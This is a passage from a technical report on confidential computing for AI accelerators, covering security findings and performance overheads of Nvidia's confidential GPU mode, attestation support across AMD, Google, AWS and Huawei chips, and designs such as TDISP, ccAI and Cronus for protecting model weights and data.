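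Two further problems involve SEC2, which can decrypt but not encrypt. First, SEC2 reports that it has finished wiping memory through a signal that the host can read and forge. The host cannot alter the wiping commands because they are signed, but a forged signal could cause the driver to treat the wipe as complete when it is not. Second, an attacker could tamper with some of SEC2's work queues and point it at a fake list of commands, though SEC2 should reject any that lack a valid signature. The remaining leak, a pointer that moves whenever a program makes a memory error, carries little risk because such errors are rare.

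None of these findings exposed weights or prompts, which is somewhat reassuring for a model owner who mainly fears theft. The reordered commands and forged signals are more worrying for a user who needs proof that the program ran unaltered (claim 4 in the earlier list), although the researchers did not turn them into an attack that changed a model's answer. In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that the design "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". They reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the bookkeeping as well.

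The sixth path is CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. It carries the weights, the user's data and the kernels, but the researchers could not reach a conclusion about it because the CUDA runtime and the part of the driver that serves it are closed-source. They could see this software fetch session keys and call the encryption library, but they offer only what they call reasoned speculation about the rest, including how it protects each kernel's arguments. While copying 8.25 gibibytes out of a Blackwell GPU, Asad and Grunseid counted 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 gibibytes, about what one would expect if the software encrypted every block.

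Nvidia also keeps the GPU's firmware closed, along with the exact handover between its processors. Outsiders cannot tell which processor produces the attestation report. It is the Foundation Security Processor according to an Nvidia talk, but SEC2 according to the patents. Gu and colleagues point out that this makes no difference to security because both are inside the trusted boundary. The uncertainty does show how much customers have to take on trust from Nvidia. The study covers only one GPU model and two driver versions, and some details may already be out of date because Nvidia changed the wiping keys during the study.

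### Why many small launches cost more than a few large ones

Confidential mode barely slows the arithmetic, because the GPU's compute units work on unencrypted data in the GPU's own memory. The slowdown comes mainly from communication with the CPU. According to NVIDIA, launching work on the GPU takes longer, and data moves more slowly between the CPU and the GPU. NVIDIA considers the slower launches more important for inference.

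A launch is the command for the GPU to run a kernel. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, used a bare test program to time launches on a B200. A launch took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. They attribute the extra 12 microseconds to the encrypted command channel. The delay is fixed, so it affects small kernels most.

Suppose a language model needs 2,500 microseconds of arithmetic to produce its next token, and the GPU has to wait for every launch, which adds 12 microseconds each time. Sending the work as 181 small kernels adds 181 × 12 = 2,172 microseconds, making the step 87% longer. Sending the same work as five large pieces adds 5 × 12 = 60 microseconds, or 2.4%. In general, for *T* microseconds of arithmetic in *N* launches, the step takes (*T* + 12*N*)/*T* times as long as the arithmetic alone.

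The figure of 181 comes from a second test program by Asad and Grunseid, which imitates a model with 36 layers of five matrix multiplications each, plus one more multiplication at the end. When the program launched the kernels one at a time, a step took 2,644 microseconds in normal mode and 6,358 in confidential mode, 2.4 times as long. They then used a CUDA graph, which records a sequence of launches so that the driver can submit them together. With the graph, a step took 2,500 microseconds in normal mode and 2,589 in confidential mode, a difference of 4%.

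The measured penalty for separate launches is about 20 microseconds per launch, more than the simple sum predicts. Asad and Grunseid themselves call 12 microseconds a minimum, and they measured about 31 microseconds when all eight GPUs were in confidential mode together. The formula is a good guide to what reduces the penalty, but it will tend to underestimate how large the penalty is.

Real inference software falls between the two extremes. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, records its work in pieces and starts a new piece at every attention layer, which leaves about 185 launches per token. At 12 microseconds each, these launches should add 2.2 milliseconds to a step. With Qwen3.5-9B and eight requests at a time, the measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. Larger batches reduce the relative overhead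 because each step does more arithmetic for the same number of launches.

The compiler therefore affects how much confidentiality slows a program. In the small program traced earlier, XLA merged four operations into one kernel. On a confidential B200, that saves three launches, or at least 36 microseconds each time the program runs.

### Moving data in and out

Second, the staging buffer slows data transfers. The CPU must encrypt everything it sends to the GPU, and Nvidia's current software uses a single CPU core per GPU to do this. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second for large transfers in confidential mode. Adding threads did not help, and with 16 threads the rate to the GPU fell to 5.4 gigabytes a second. Elsewhere, their paper reports 3.5 gigabytes a second, compared with 51.6 in normal mode. At these rates, loading 100 gigabytes of weights takes about two seconds in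 normal mode and between 10 and 29 seconds in confidential mode.

A server that loads a model once and keeps it in GPU memory can tolerate that. The design works badly for a server that swaps models in and out or keeps part of a model in the CPU's memory to save space.

Small transfers can slow a server more than large ones. After each step, the server copies the new tokens back to the CPU, normally while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, the copy goes through the staging buffer and the software waits for it to finish, so the GPU sits idle. This cut throughput by 34% to 39% when SGLang, another program for serving models, ran the small model Qwen3-8B. At 64 simultaneous requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time, down from 74%. Power consumption also fell, which could mislead an operator into thinking the confidential server was more efficient.

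Asad and Grunseid checked this explanation with Nemotron-3-Super-120B, whose design rules out such overlap. Each step needs the previous step's result, so the GPU has to wait in either mode, and the loss was only 1.7% to 2.8%. They then patched SGLang so that a separate thread handles the copy. On Qwen2.5-72B, the loss at up to 32 simultaneous requests fell to 0–0.6%, which is within the noise. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

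### The benchmarks side by side

In their June 2026 benchmark, Asad and Grunseid ran each test twice on a server with Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200s, once with confidential mode and the CPU's TEE on and once with both off. The comparison is useful because the disks, models and GPUs stayed the same. They assumed the system was secure and measured only the performance loss. For inference, they report a loss of 1% to 3% on a well-configured system, compared with 30% to 40% with standard software.

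With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds a third source of overhead. Asad and Grunseid found that raw transfers between GPUs lost 11% to 18% of their bandwidth and that the time for small writes rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds, although Nvidia had told customers that the link would encrypt at near full speed. The slowdown users see depends on how often the GPUs exchange data. In tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of every multiplication, and the GPUs combine the parts at every layer. Most of the slowdown occurs while the model processes the prompt, when the GPUs exchange results for all the prompt's tokens at once.

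Short answers therefore lose the most throughput. On eight B200s, with a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the mixture-of-experts model MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its throughput when it wrote 256 tokens and 1.1% when it wrote 2,048. Each figure comes from a single run. In repeated runs, the loss at 2,048 tokens was about 3%, so the loss does shrink with longer answers, but a little less than the single runs suggest. Four GPUs lost 1.5% and delivered 94% of the throughput of eight.

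| Test | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One B200, Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 34–39% less throughput |
| One B200, Nemotron-3-Super-120B, standard SGLang | 1.7–2.8% less |
| One B200, Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | Median 1.2% less, worst 6.5% |
| Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang, long answers | 1.5% less |
| Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang, long answers | About 3% less |
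| Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang, short answers | About 14% less |
| Eight B200s, training, 16-bit dense or tuned mixture-of-experts model | 11–13% more time per step |
| Eight B200s, training, dense model with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |
| HGX B300 server, Qwen3.5-397B, patched SGLang (NVIDIA) | 1.0–7.5% less throughput |

The last row is the basis for Nvidia's claim that confidential inference reaches "up to 98%" of normal performance. Nvidia tested the newer B300 at seven load levels, from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, with prompts of 1,024 and 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024 tokens. Performance fell by at most 3.6% with the long prompts and 7.5% with the short ones. The average loss across all 14 settings was just under 4%, so 96% would be a fairer summary than 98%. Nvidia lists the time to the first token among the things it measured, but leaves it out of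 the table. This omission is unfortunate because the delay depends mainly on how fast the model processes the prompt.

The two sets of results broadly agree, and both come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing. They may well not cover a buyer's workload. The hospital, for example, sends long records and wants brief answers. In one test close to that pattern, with a 32,000-token prompt and a 256-token answer, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.5% on four GPUs with tensor parallelism, while Qwen3.5-397B lost 1.9% on eight GPUs without it. Asad and Grunseid conclude that confidential services should avoid tensor parallelism for long prompts. The mechanism makes sense, but the two runs also used different models and numbers of GPUs, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from the parallelism alone.

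### Speed does not move with the program

The fixes that cut the loss from over 30% to a few per cent are all changes to software for Nvidia's chips. They include the separate copying thread in SGLang and fuller use of CUDA graphs. Another fix is to FlashInfer, a kernel library that times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. Nvidia disables the usual timing function in confidential mode because precise timings could leak information, so FlashInfer was choosing kernels based on meaningless numbers. It now reads a timer register on the GPU instead.

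Most programs that use a standard framework can run in confidential mode without code changes, as Nvidia advertises. But the release notes for driver 580 list dozens of CUDA functions that do not work in this mode, and Nvidia expected 11 of its own sample programs to fail. For instance, programs cannot register ordinary CPU memory for fast access by the GPU. A GPU also cannot exchange data directly with a network card, so traffic between servers has to pass through the CPU and its slow encrypted channel at each end. This makes it harder to spread one model over several machines, though Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead.

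All of this happens below the level that a portable runtime exposes. A model's StableHLO text doesn't describe staging buffers or launch overhead, so the developer cannot fix a slow confidential run by editing the model, and whoever maintains the backend for that chip has to fix it. Another maker's accelerator may encrypt its link in hardware or group its work into far fewer launches, and in either case the 12-microsecond overhead will not carry over. A team that has tuned its service on confidential Nvidia GPUs can move the model to a different chip, but it has to measure the overhead of protection again there and may find that nobody has yet written the backend fixes.

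## Finding out what each accelerator can attest

A team that wants to move a protected model off Nvidia hardware first needs to know what the new accelerator can attest. Product pages are a poor guide because words like "secure" and "attested" can describe the accelerator, the CPU beside it or the whole server.

### Five questions for the maker

*SoK*, a survey by Wang, Huang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, works out what an attacker can do when parts of an accelerator's attestation system are missing. Its analysis supports much of the following list.

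1. Does the accelerator have its own root of trust? Without one, an attacker can substitute an emulated or modified device. A separate security chip on the circuit board is better than nothing, but Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) warns that attackers can tamper with the slow connection between such a chip and the processor it checks.
2. Does the accelerator sign its own evidence? Many data sheets advertise only secure boot, which by itself proves nothing to a remote party. If the CPU reports on the accelerator's behalf, the relying party also has to trust the CPU's software.
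3. How does it protect its memory and its links? The buyer should ask separately about the accelerator's memory, the link to the CPU and the links to other accelerators, and whether each has encryption or only access control. Wang and colleagues see little physical risk to memory stacked inside the chip's package, but they warn that attackers can probe memory chips mounted on the board.
4. Does the maker publish reference values? A verifier that doesn't know the correct measurements cannot spot malicious firmware, even if the signature is valid.
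5. Can someone other than the operator check the evidence? The customer needs the evidence itself, the certificates and the reference values, or at least a verifier that the operator does not run.

AMD's *SPDM Attestation* describes a file of reference values for the Alveo MA35D, a video-processing card. Each entry has a key that matches the position of one measurement in the card's evidence. Some entries hold a hash, and others hold plain data, such as a string of firmware version numbers. The file is signed, so a verifier can detect changes to it. NVIDIA publishes its reference values online and also offers to check evidence remotely.

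On the last question, *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) gives an example from Google Cloud. Customers of Confidential Space, a Google service for pooling private data, can have Intel's verifier check the environment before they release their keys. They already trust Intel because it makes the CPU, and they no longer have to rely on Google's verdict.

Besides asking the maker, a buyer should borrow a machine, send it a nonce and check the reply without the operator's help. The buyer can then restart the machine with debugging on, or with outdated firmware, and see whether the verifier rejects it. If the verifier still accepts the machine, either the evidence doesn't cover the change or the policy doesn't check it.

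### What the NDSS survey counted

Wang and colleagues found that 34 of the 44 accelerator devices used in the research they surveyed had no attestation. Researchers had added at least basic attestation to seven others, six of which were Xilinx FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure. Only three vendors had a complete mechanism: Nvidia on the H100, Huawei on the Ascend 910A and Graphcore on the GC200.

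These numbers don't measure market share. The researchers searched Google Scholar for combinations of accelerator terms (GPU, TPU, FPGA and so on) and TEE terms. The search returned more than 20,000 results, and they stopped at the 200th because most of the later ones were irrelevant. They kept work that used a TEE mechanism to protect an accelerator, and they required academic papers to describe a detailed defence of the accelerator's own workflow. They then followed citations in both directions. This left 51 designs, four of them from industry, and the 44 devices are the hardware those designs ran on.

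The sample therefore reflects what academics could buy, modify or simulate. Of the 34 devices without attestation, 18 are from Nvidia, including gaming cards as old as the GTX 460 SE and GTX 580. The two AMD devices are also gaming cards. Both Google devices are early TPUs (versions 1 and 3), which the researchers only simulated. The sample has no AMD Instinct GPU, recent TPU or Trainium, so the count is very weak evidence about the chips on which AI companies now run their largest models.

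It is more informative about the research. A design tested on a chip that cannot identify itself relies on someone supplying the missing root of trust, and a buyer cannot assume that anyone will. Of the three successes, the survey's evidence for Huawei and Graphcore comes from research papers (GuardAIn and ITX), whereas the H100's mechanism is part of a product that customers can rent.

### AMD's Instinct GPUs

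AMD's claims have grown with each generation. The Instinct GPUs that elsiejang1 reviewed in early 2026 had no TEE of their own. AMD's 2025 data sheet for the MI350X lists secure boot and "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation". DICE is an industry standard for deriving a device's keys from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware. AMD does not define "platform-level" in the data sheet, but the phrase suggests that the identity belongs to the board or server rather than to each GPU.

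AMD dates the launch of the next chip, the MI455X, to 23 July 2026, five months after the NDSS survey. AMD's technical white paper, the best source on the chip, describes a root of trust in the GPU's silicon and support for SPDM, the protocol that Nvidia's driver and GPU use to set up their session. SPDM can also carry signed measurements. A cryptographic unit can encrypt traffic between GPUs with AES-256-GCM, a standard cipher. This encryption is optional, so a verifier would need evidence that it is on. AMD says a virtual machine's protection extends across all the GPUs it uses. A single rack can connect 72 GPUs.

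In a marketing brief, AMD (2026) also promises "device-level DICE identity and attestation", along with runtime attestation and memory encryption. Buyers would welcome the change from "platform-level" to "device-level", but the brief does not explain what runtime attestation measures or whether the encrypted memory belongs to the GPU or the CPU. The launch announcement from AMD (2026) mentions secure boot and encrypted links but not attestation.

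The white paper also states that the MI455X "supports a trusted execution environment (TEE) with Trusted I/O". That could mean the GPU has a TEE, or that it can join one on the CPU. A model owner's engineers should first confirm with AMD which is correct.

### Caliptra, an open root of trust

Wang and colleagues report that AMD plans to build Caliptra into future GPUs. Caliptra is a root of trust that any chipmaker can add to its own design. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), the project publishes the specification, the circuit design and the firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded it, and major technical decisions need three-quarters of their votes.

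Caliptra is a block inside a chip that takes the measurements and signs them. It would help anyone with a mixed fleet, because two makers that used it would measure and sign in much the same way. Outsiders could also read its code. Converge Digest also reported that AMD plans for the MI400 series to support attestation under the standards of the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data centre hardware.

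Caliptra covers only the first two questions on the list. It does not encrypt an accelerator's memory or keep the host out of it, and each maker still has to certify its own chips and publish reference values for the rest of its firmware. Publishing the code also does not prove that a factory built the chip from it. AMD's description of the MI455X's root of trust does not name Caliptra, so the plan may not have reached that chip yet.

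### Two accounts of Google's TPUs

Published statements about TPUs seem to contradict each other. Google's technical brief *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (November 2025) states that the company extended its Titanium security architecture to TPUs, starting with the sixth generation, Trillium. But elsiejang1 attended an October 2025 workshop where a Google representative confirmed that TPUs did not yet support accelerator-level confidential computing and said that more demand might put it on the roadmap.

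Google's Private AI Compute service runs Gemini models on personal data, for example from Pixel phones. A request passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's network address so that an insider cannot pick out one person's traffic. The phone then opens an encrypted connection to a frontend server inside an AMD SEV-SNP confidential virtual machine, and the two attest to each other. The frontend passes the request through further servers to the TPU machines that run the model. At each step, the servers check each other's credentials, which Google issues only to machines whose attestation matches its internal reference values.

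The phone therefore never examines evidence from a TPU. It trusts the frontend, which trusts the next server, and so on. The root of trust for these checks is Titan, a separate Google chip that sits between a machine's boot storage and its main processors. Google also removed command-line access to the TPU machines, even for emergencies. It calls the result a "hardened TPU platform" rather than a TEE, and describes its properties as "comparable to a typical TEE".

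Titanium, as Google Cloud described it in 2024, includes Caliptra, Titan chips, custom motherboards, processors that handle encryption, and confidential computing enclaves. Google could extend some of these parts to Trillium without giving the TPU an enclave. The same description mentions CPUs, GPUs and TPUs for Caliptra, but only CPUs and GPUs for confidential computing.

Both statements can be true. The brief concerns a platform on which Google verifies its own machines and locks out its own administrators, while the representative was speaking about a TEE that includes the accelerator and provides evidence a customer could check. elsiejang1 found that the seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, has a root of trust and secure boot, but no documented memory encryption on the chip.

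An outside model owner would have difficulty relying on the hardened platform. At launch, Google offered an external audit and a public ledger containing hashes of the programs it uses. The ledger commits Google to a list of programs, but it cannot show which program handled a particular request. Google planned, in a later release, to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

### The TPU 8tx

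As far as Google's announcements show, its cloud customers still had no confidential TPU in June 2026. That month, Lugani and Narjala, who work on confidential computing at Google, listed several confidential accelerators. All were Nvidia GPUs, including those Google supplies for Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

That changed, at least on paper, on 9 November, when Google announced the TPU 8tx for confidential inference. Infobae's *Google presenta las nuevas TPU 8tx y 8i Max* (2026) quotes Google's infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, as saying that some heavily regulated customers had asked for specialised encryption, which fits the representative's remark about demand. Business Standard's *TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* reports Google's claim that data and model weights stay protected during processing.

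According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*, the 8tx uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t, a training chip announced in April, but replaces Google's Arm-based host CPU with an AMD EPYC. Google, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026), says it has designed a new system, not a new chip. The 8t silicon may already have contained security features that only needed a suitable host. Alternatively, the AMD CPU's TEE may provide most of the protection, with the TPU attached to it, as in the weaker fallback that Pattern Labs and Anthropic described. Google has not published enough to distinguish between these possibilities. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, still lists the 8tx as "coming soon".

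### Trainium, Ascend and the comparison

AWS protects Trainium mainly through Nitro, the hardware and software that isolate customers on its servers from each other and from AWS staff. elsiejang1 notes that AWS can verify a machine's software before anyone decrypts the weights. But Nitro Enclaves, its isolated environments, have historically run only on the CPU. Public documents also describe no memory encryption on Trainium comparable to Nvidia's confidential mode. Nvidia's H100 relies on access control rather than encryption to protect its main memory, so whether Trainium encrypts its memory matters less than whether it can keep the host out and sign evidence of this.

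GuardAIn gives Huawei's Ascend 910A a root of trust, an encryption engine and attestation without needing a TEE in the CPU. This is a stronger design than any documented for Trainium, but it is a research result on one older chip. A buyer of a newer Ascend would have to ask Huawei whether the product includes it.

In the table, "unclear" means that the evidence discussed above does not settle the point.

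| Accelerator and date of information | Root of trust and signed evidence | Memory and links | Reference values and outside checks | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300, early 2026 | Unclear; no TEE on the GPU | Can use an encrypted link to the CPU | Unclear | elsiejang1's review |
| AMD MI350, 2025 | "Platform-level" identity and attestation | "Link security" between GPUs, method unclear | Unclear | Marketing data sheet |
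| AMD MI455X, July 2026 | Root of trust on the GPU; "device-level" attestation in marketing only | Optional encryption between GPUs; memory encryption in marketing only | Unclear | White paper and marketing brief |
| Google Trillium, November 2025 | Titan chip attests the machine | Hardened platform, no documented TEE on the TPU | Internal values; outside inspection planned | Technical brief |
| Google Ironwood, early 2026 | Root of trust on the TPU; signed evidence unclear | No documented memory encryption on the chip | Unclear | elsiejang1's review |
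| Google TPU 8tx, November 2026 | Unclear | Protection during processing promised | Unclear | Announcement only, not yet shipping |
| AWS Trainium, early 2026 | Nitro attests the server's software; chip unclear | No documented memory encryption on the chip | Unclear | elsiejang1's review |
| Huawei Ascend 910A, February 2026 | Both, in GuardAIn | Encryption engine on the chip | Unclear | Research survey |

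The column on outside checks is the emptiest, and it matters most for TPUs and Trainium because Google and AWS design these chips and operate the machines that contain them. The same company could certify the device, supply the reference values and run the verifier. If it does, attestation can still protect a customer from a rogue administrator or an intruder in part of the company, but not from the company itself.

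A cautious model owner would treat "unclear" as "no" until a test shows otherwise. The owner would also write key-release rules for specific chip generations, because the claims made for AMD Instinct chips vary widely between generations. Under these rules, the owner could send the weights to Nvidia's confidential GPUs today and perhaps to the MI455X after testing.

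## Protecting different accelerators through one interface

Restricting the weights to chips with proven attestation rules out much of a mixed pool of accelerators. The owner could use more of the pool by putting one security layer in front of many kinds of accelerator, but few designs do this. The NDSS survey by Wang and colleagues found that 43 of 51 designs served a single type of accelerator, and 40 worked with only one CPU architecture.

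CPUs communicate with different accelerators in much the same way. The CPU writes short commands to a device's control registers, and the device copies bulk data to and from the CPU's memory by itself, through direct memory access (DMA). But according to the survey, accelerators differ in how they run jobs and manage memory, and outsiders cannot adapt closed-source libraries such as Nvidia's CUDA. A designer who builds protection into one chip's driver or circuits therefore has to start again for the next chip.

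The eight exceptions all keep their common layer outside the accelerator. Three use standards for the PCIe link, three put a controller between the host and the accelerator, and two depend mainly on trusted software on the host. Building the protection into the accelerator gives up this generality, but it can remove the host from the trusted computing base altogether.

### Standards for the PCIe link

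Three standards each provide part of the protection. SPDM, which Nvidia's GPUs already use, covers the device's identity, signed measurements and keys. With IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption), hardware at each end of the link encrypts the packets and detects any change to them. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) defines how a device, or a share of one, joins a confidential virtual machine.

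TDISP requires a trusted manager on both the CPU and the device. The CPU's manager is isolated from the hypervisor, and the device's manager controls the interfaces that can be assigned to a virtual machine. The managers exchange commands over an SPDM channel, while IDE protects the workload's data in transit. Intel's TDX Connect, AMD's SEV-TIO and Arm's RME-DA use this design with different software on the CPU. The survey puts the CPU's manager at about 35,000 lines of code for Intel, 5,000 for AMD and 33,000 for Arm, excluding the firmware beneath it.

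*ACAI* (Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues) describes the whole process for Arm's confidential computing architecture. It is a research design with its own checks, but it uses SPDM and IDE and shows why the order of the steps matters. A device goes from unassigned to running as follows.

1. The untrusted hypervisor resets the accelerator, turns off its debugging features and sets up its PCIe configuration.
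2. The hypervisor moves the device's registers and configuration into protected memory that belongs to the confidential virtual machine. This locks the hypervisor out, and trusted software checks that it has done the job properly.
3. The monitor, which is Arm's most privileged firmware, finds the device on the bus again and checks that no other virtual machine owns it.
4. The monitor opens an SPDM session with the device and loads a new IDE key into the root port, the CPU's end of the link.
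5. Only now does the monitor read the device's configuration and signed report. If someone swaps the device after step 4, the replacement doesn't have the key.
6. Trusted software adds the device's report to the virtual machine's own evidence. A remote verifier can then check the accelerator's firmware and debug settings before anyone releases a secret.
7. The virtual machine chooses which of its memory pages to share, and trusted software opens those pages to the device. The accelerator can now read and write them directly. If another device sends packets under a forged identity, they fail to decrypt and the root port discards them.

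When the virtual machine shuts down, the monitor removes the device's access and the hardware wipes the memory.

Direct access should have much less overhead than the staging buffer that Nvidia's current software uses. Sridhara and colleagues count three copies and two rounds of software encryption or decryption for a transfer through a staging buffer. With direct access, a transfer takes one copy, and hardware does all the encryption.

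Encrypting the link isn't enough. IDE's designers did not have an untrusted hypervisor in mind, and on an ordinary PCIe 5 system the hypervisor can access the keys. The user therefore has to trust the CPU's manager to protect them. The user also has to trust the makers of the CPU and the accelerator, the accelerator's firmware, and the driver inside the virtual machine. A common link standard doesn't make that driver any smaller, and the survey counted 1.4 million lines for Nvidia's GPUs and 5 million for AMD's.

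TDISP excludes almost every older accelerator because it requires new hardware in the CPU, the root port and the accelerator. It also excludes remote ones. *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale* points out that these standards cover only a device attached directly to the CPU's machine, whereas data centres often group accelerators in separate racks.

The standards also stop at the edge of the device, so they don't encrypt the memory chips on the accelerator's board. If a manufacturer adds that encryption, it may create new overhead, because CPUs typically encrypt memory in 64-byte blocks, while accelerators work more efficiently with blocks of kilobytes or megabytes. In the survey's simulations of language models on a system with mismatched block sizes, the extra work caused an overhead of 40% to 45% during text generation. Direct access would avoid part of that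 overhead by removing the staging buffer, but the data would still have to be re-encrypted.

### A controller in front of the accelerator

An older accelerator cannot encrypt its end of the link, but a separate device can do it for the accelerator. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) built such a device in *ccAI*. Its two parts are a controller, which sits between the server's PCIe bus and the accelerator, and an adaptor, which is a small kernel module inside a confidential virtual machine. The lead author and several co-authors also wrote the NDSS survey, so the survey is not an independent check on this design.

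1. At startup, a root of trust in the controller measures the controller's firmware and circuit configuration. The remote user checks signed evidence about the controller and the virtual machine, which then agree on encryption keys.
2. The accelerator's ordinary driver prepares a transfer. The adaptor gets the address and size of the data from the controller, encrypts the data and puts it in a staging buffer.
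3. The controller's packet filter reads the header of every packet on its way to or from the accelerator. One table rejects requests from anyone except the authorised virtual machine. Another looks at the packet's type, sender, receiver and address, and chooses how to treat it.
4. The controller decrypts the data and passes it to the accelerator over a private PCIe link. Results come back by the same route, and the controller encrypts them before they reach the host.
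5. When the job ends, the controller has the accelerator reset to clear its memory, and both sides destroy their keys.

The filter treats packets in four ways. It drops unauthorised ones. Weights, user data and results are encrypted and checked for integrity. Commands and generic model code are sent unencrypted, but the controller checks that nobody has altered them and inspects sensitive settings, such as the register that locates the accelerator's page table. Interrupts and harmless status readings pass straight through.

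This sorting lets ccAI protect chips that have no encryption of their own without changing the accelerator, its driver or the application. A portable runtime can therefore keep its existing plugin for each chip. However, somebody has to write filter rules that identify the sensitive addresses on each accelerator, and a new accelerator may need a patch to the adaptor. A mistake in the rules could let weights cross the bus unencrypted.

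Wang and colleagues built the controller on an Intel Agilex 7 FPGA and tested it with five accelerators: Nvidia's A100, T4 and RTX 4090 Ti (as the paper calls it), Tenstorrent's N150d and Enflame's S60. The adaptor and its supporting modules added 3,100 lines of code to the virtual machine. With one request at a time, the slowdown was 2.4% or less on all five accelerators. The T4 and N150d ran a much smaller model than the others because they had too little memory for Llama-2-7B.

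The headline range of 0.05% to 5.67% comes from more detailed tests of Llama-2-7B on the A100. Total response time rose by 0.05% to 0.71% with one request at a time, depending on the number of tokens, and by 5.67% with 48 requests at once. One result, a 6.13% increase in the wait for the first token at 512 tokens, falls outside this range. Across nine models, the largest increase in response time was 4.76%.

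These low figures depend on several optimizations. In an early version, the adaptor and controller exchanged a message for each small piece of a transfer. Batching those messages, using the CPU's encryption instructions and spreading the work over more CPU cores made responses roughly eight to ten times faster. Wang and colleagues contrast ccAI with older studies in which confidential mode on an H100 added more than 20% to response times. That comparison is now out of date, given the software fixes that Asad and Grunseid tested on a B200.

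The weakest point is the accelerator's firmware. ccAI assumes that the firmware contains no malicious code and that something protects its integrity. The controller can collect evidence from an accelerator that has its own root of trust, but most of the chips that need ccAI don't have one. For those, the paper suggests attestation in software or a direct connection from the accelerator to the controller's root of trust, which the vendor would have to supply. Malicious firmware would be on the unencrypted side of the controller, where it could change an answer without detection and might leak data in the status readings that the filter lets through. ccAI can prove that the controller is genuine and correctly configured (claims 1 and 2 in the earlier list), but it has to assume the same about many accelerators.

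The user also has to trust the controller's manufacturer and a sealed chassis that holds the controller and the accelerator. Pressure and temperature sensors monitor the chassis, and the controller includes their readings in its evidence.

Scale is another difficulty. Each controller in the prototype serves one accelerator and one virtual machine. The filter inspects only PCIe packets, so traffic over direct links between GPUs, such as NVLink, would bypass it. The largest model tested had 83 billion parameters, and the researchers had to compress its weights to two bits each to run it. The controller also cannot yet protect GPUs that use Nvidia's SXM connector, which is common in large AI servers. Wang and colleagues say they could adapt the design if the connector's packet format were public.

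### One controller for a rack

Dhar and colleagues, from Huawei's Zurich research centre and ETH Zurich, put the controller at the rack level. The controller shares a tamper-detecting container with all the accelerators that lack a TEE. Accelerators that have a TEE stay outside and communicate directly with confidential virtual machines, so much of the traffic bypasses the controller.

A customer submits a list of the devices a job needs, and the cloud company's software allocates them. The controller checks that no other job is using the older accelerators and cuts their power to force a reset. It then gathers evidence from the CPU and from any accelerators that can sign their own, adds its own evidence and sends everything to the customer's verifier. If the verifier accepts the evidence, it and the controller agree on a key for that job. The controller records the key in a routing table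 with the job's list of devices.

From then on, data between the virtual machine and the controller is encrypted. Data inside the container is unencrypted, and the controller only allows traffic between devices in the same job. If a job uses older accelerators in two racks, the controllers encrypt the traffic between them. When the job ends, the controller resets the devices again and deletes the entry.

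The design uses a power reset in place of attestation for the older accelerators. Dhar and colleagues reason that the reset makes a device load its factory firmware and settings. This works only if an attacker cannot overwrite the stored factory copy, so in practice the design depends on trustworthy firmware, much as ccAI does. Unlike ccAI, it also needs a small change to each device's driver.

The reported overhead averages 1.5% to 5% for storage, database and image-recognition workloads. The researchers laid out the controller's data path as a chip design of 0.46 square millimetres and fed it recorded or simulated traffic, so these aren't measurements from a working rack. The claim that one controller can serve 2,236 accelerators comes from a calculation for RetinaNet, an image model that needs only 5.4 megabytes of input a second. The same calculation gives as few as 53 accelerators for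 ResNet-34, another image model.

Large language models could need much more bandwidth. One controller chip handles about 13 gigabytes a second, a quarter of the rate that Asad and Grunseid measured between a CPU and a single B200 in normal mode. A rack that often moves weights or intermediate results between machines would need many such chips.

### Trusted software on the host

A buyer who cannot add hardware can try to isolate the accelerator with software that the hypervisor or operating system cannot change. *CRONUS* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues) does this with Arm's TrustZone, which divides a machine into a normal world and a secure one. Each accelerator gets its own partition in the secure world, with a small operating system and that accelerator's driver. The partition isolates a faulty or malicious driver from the others, so the only drivers a customer has to trust are those for the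 accelerators the job uses.

A program on Cronus starts in a protected area on the CPU. The customer checks the attestation evidence and sends encrypted data, which the program decrypts inside that area. To use a GPU, the program creates a second protected area in the GPU's partition. The two areas attest to each other and set up shared memory that the normal world cannot read. The CPU area then streams commands through this memory and waits only when it needs a result. This is faster than waiting after every command, and it prevents the normal operating system from reordering or repeating commands.

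Jiang and colleagues tested Cronus on CPUs, an Nvidia GTX 2080 and an open-source accelerator called VTA, and found that it added less than 7.1% to computing time. When an accelerator failed, Cronus could restart that accelerator's partition in a fraction of a second without rebooting the whole machine. Several jobs could also share an accelerator, which raised throughput by up to 63.4%.

Cronus does not modify accelerators, but it requires each one to hold a secret key that proves it is genuine, and many older accelerators have no such key. It also needs an Arm processor with a secure-world hypervisor, or something equivalent, which excludes most Intel and AMD servers. Data crosses the bus unencrypted, so Cronus does not defend against someone who physically taps the bus.

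ACAI closes that gap by combining trusted software with IDE. The software enforces five rules: each accelerator has an identity that others cannot forge; it belongs to one virtual machine; it and that virtual machine use the same map of memory; each physical page appears only once in that map; and no two accelerators share a page. Before changing what a device can access, the software checks the request against these rules. The monitor also turns off a PCIe performance feature that would let a device skip the checks.

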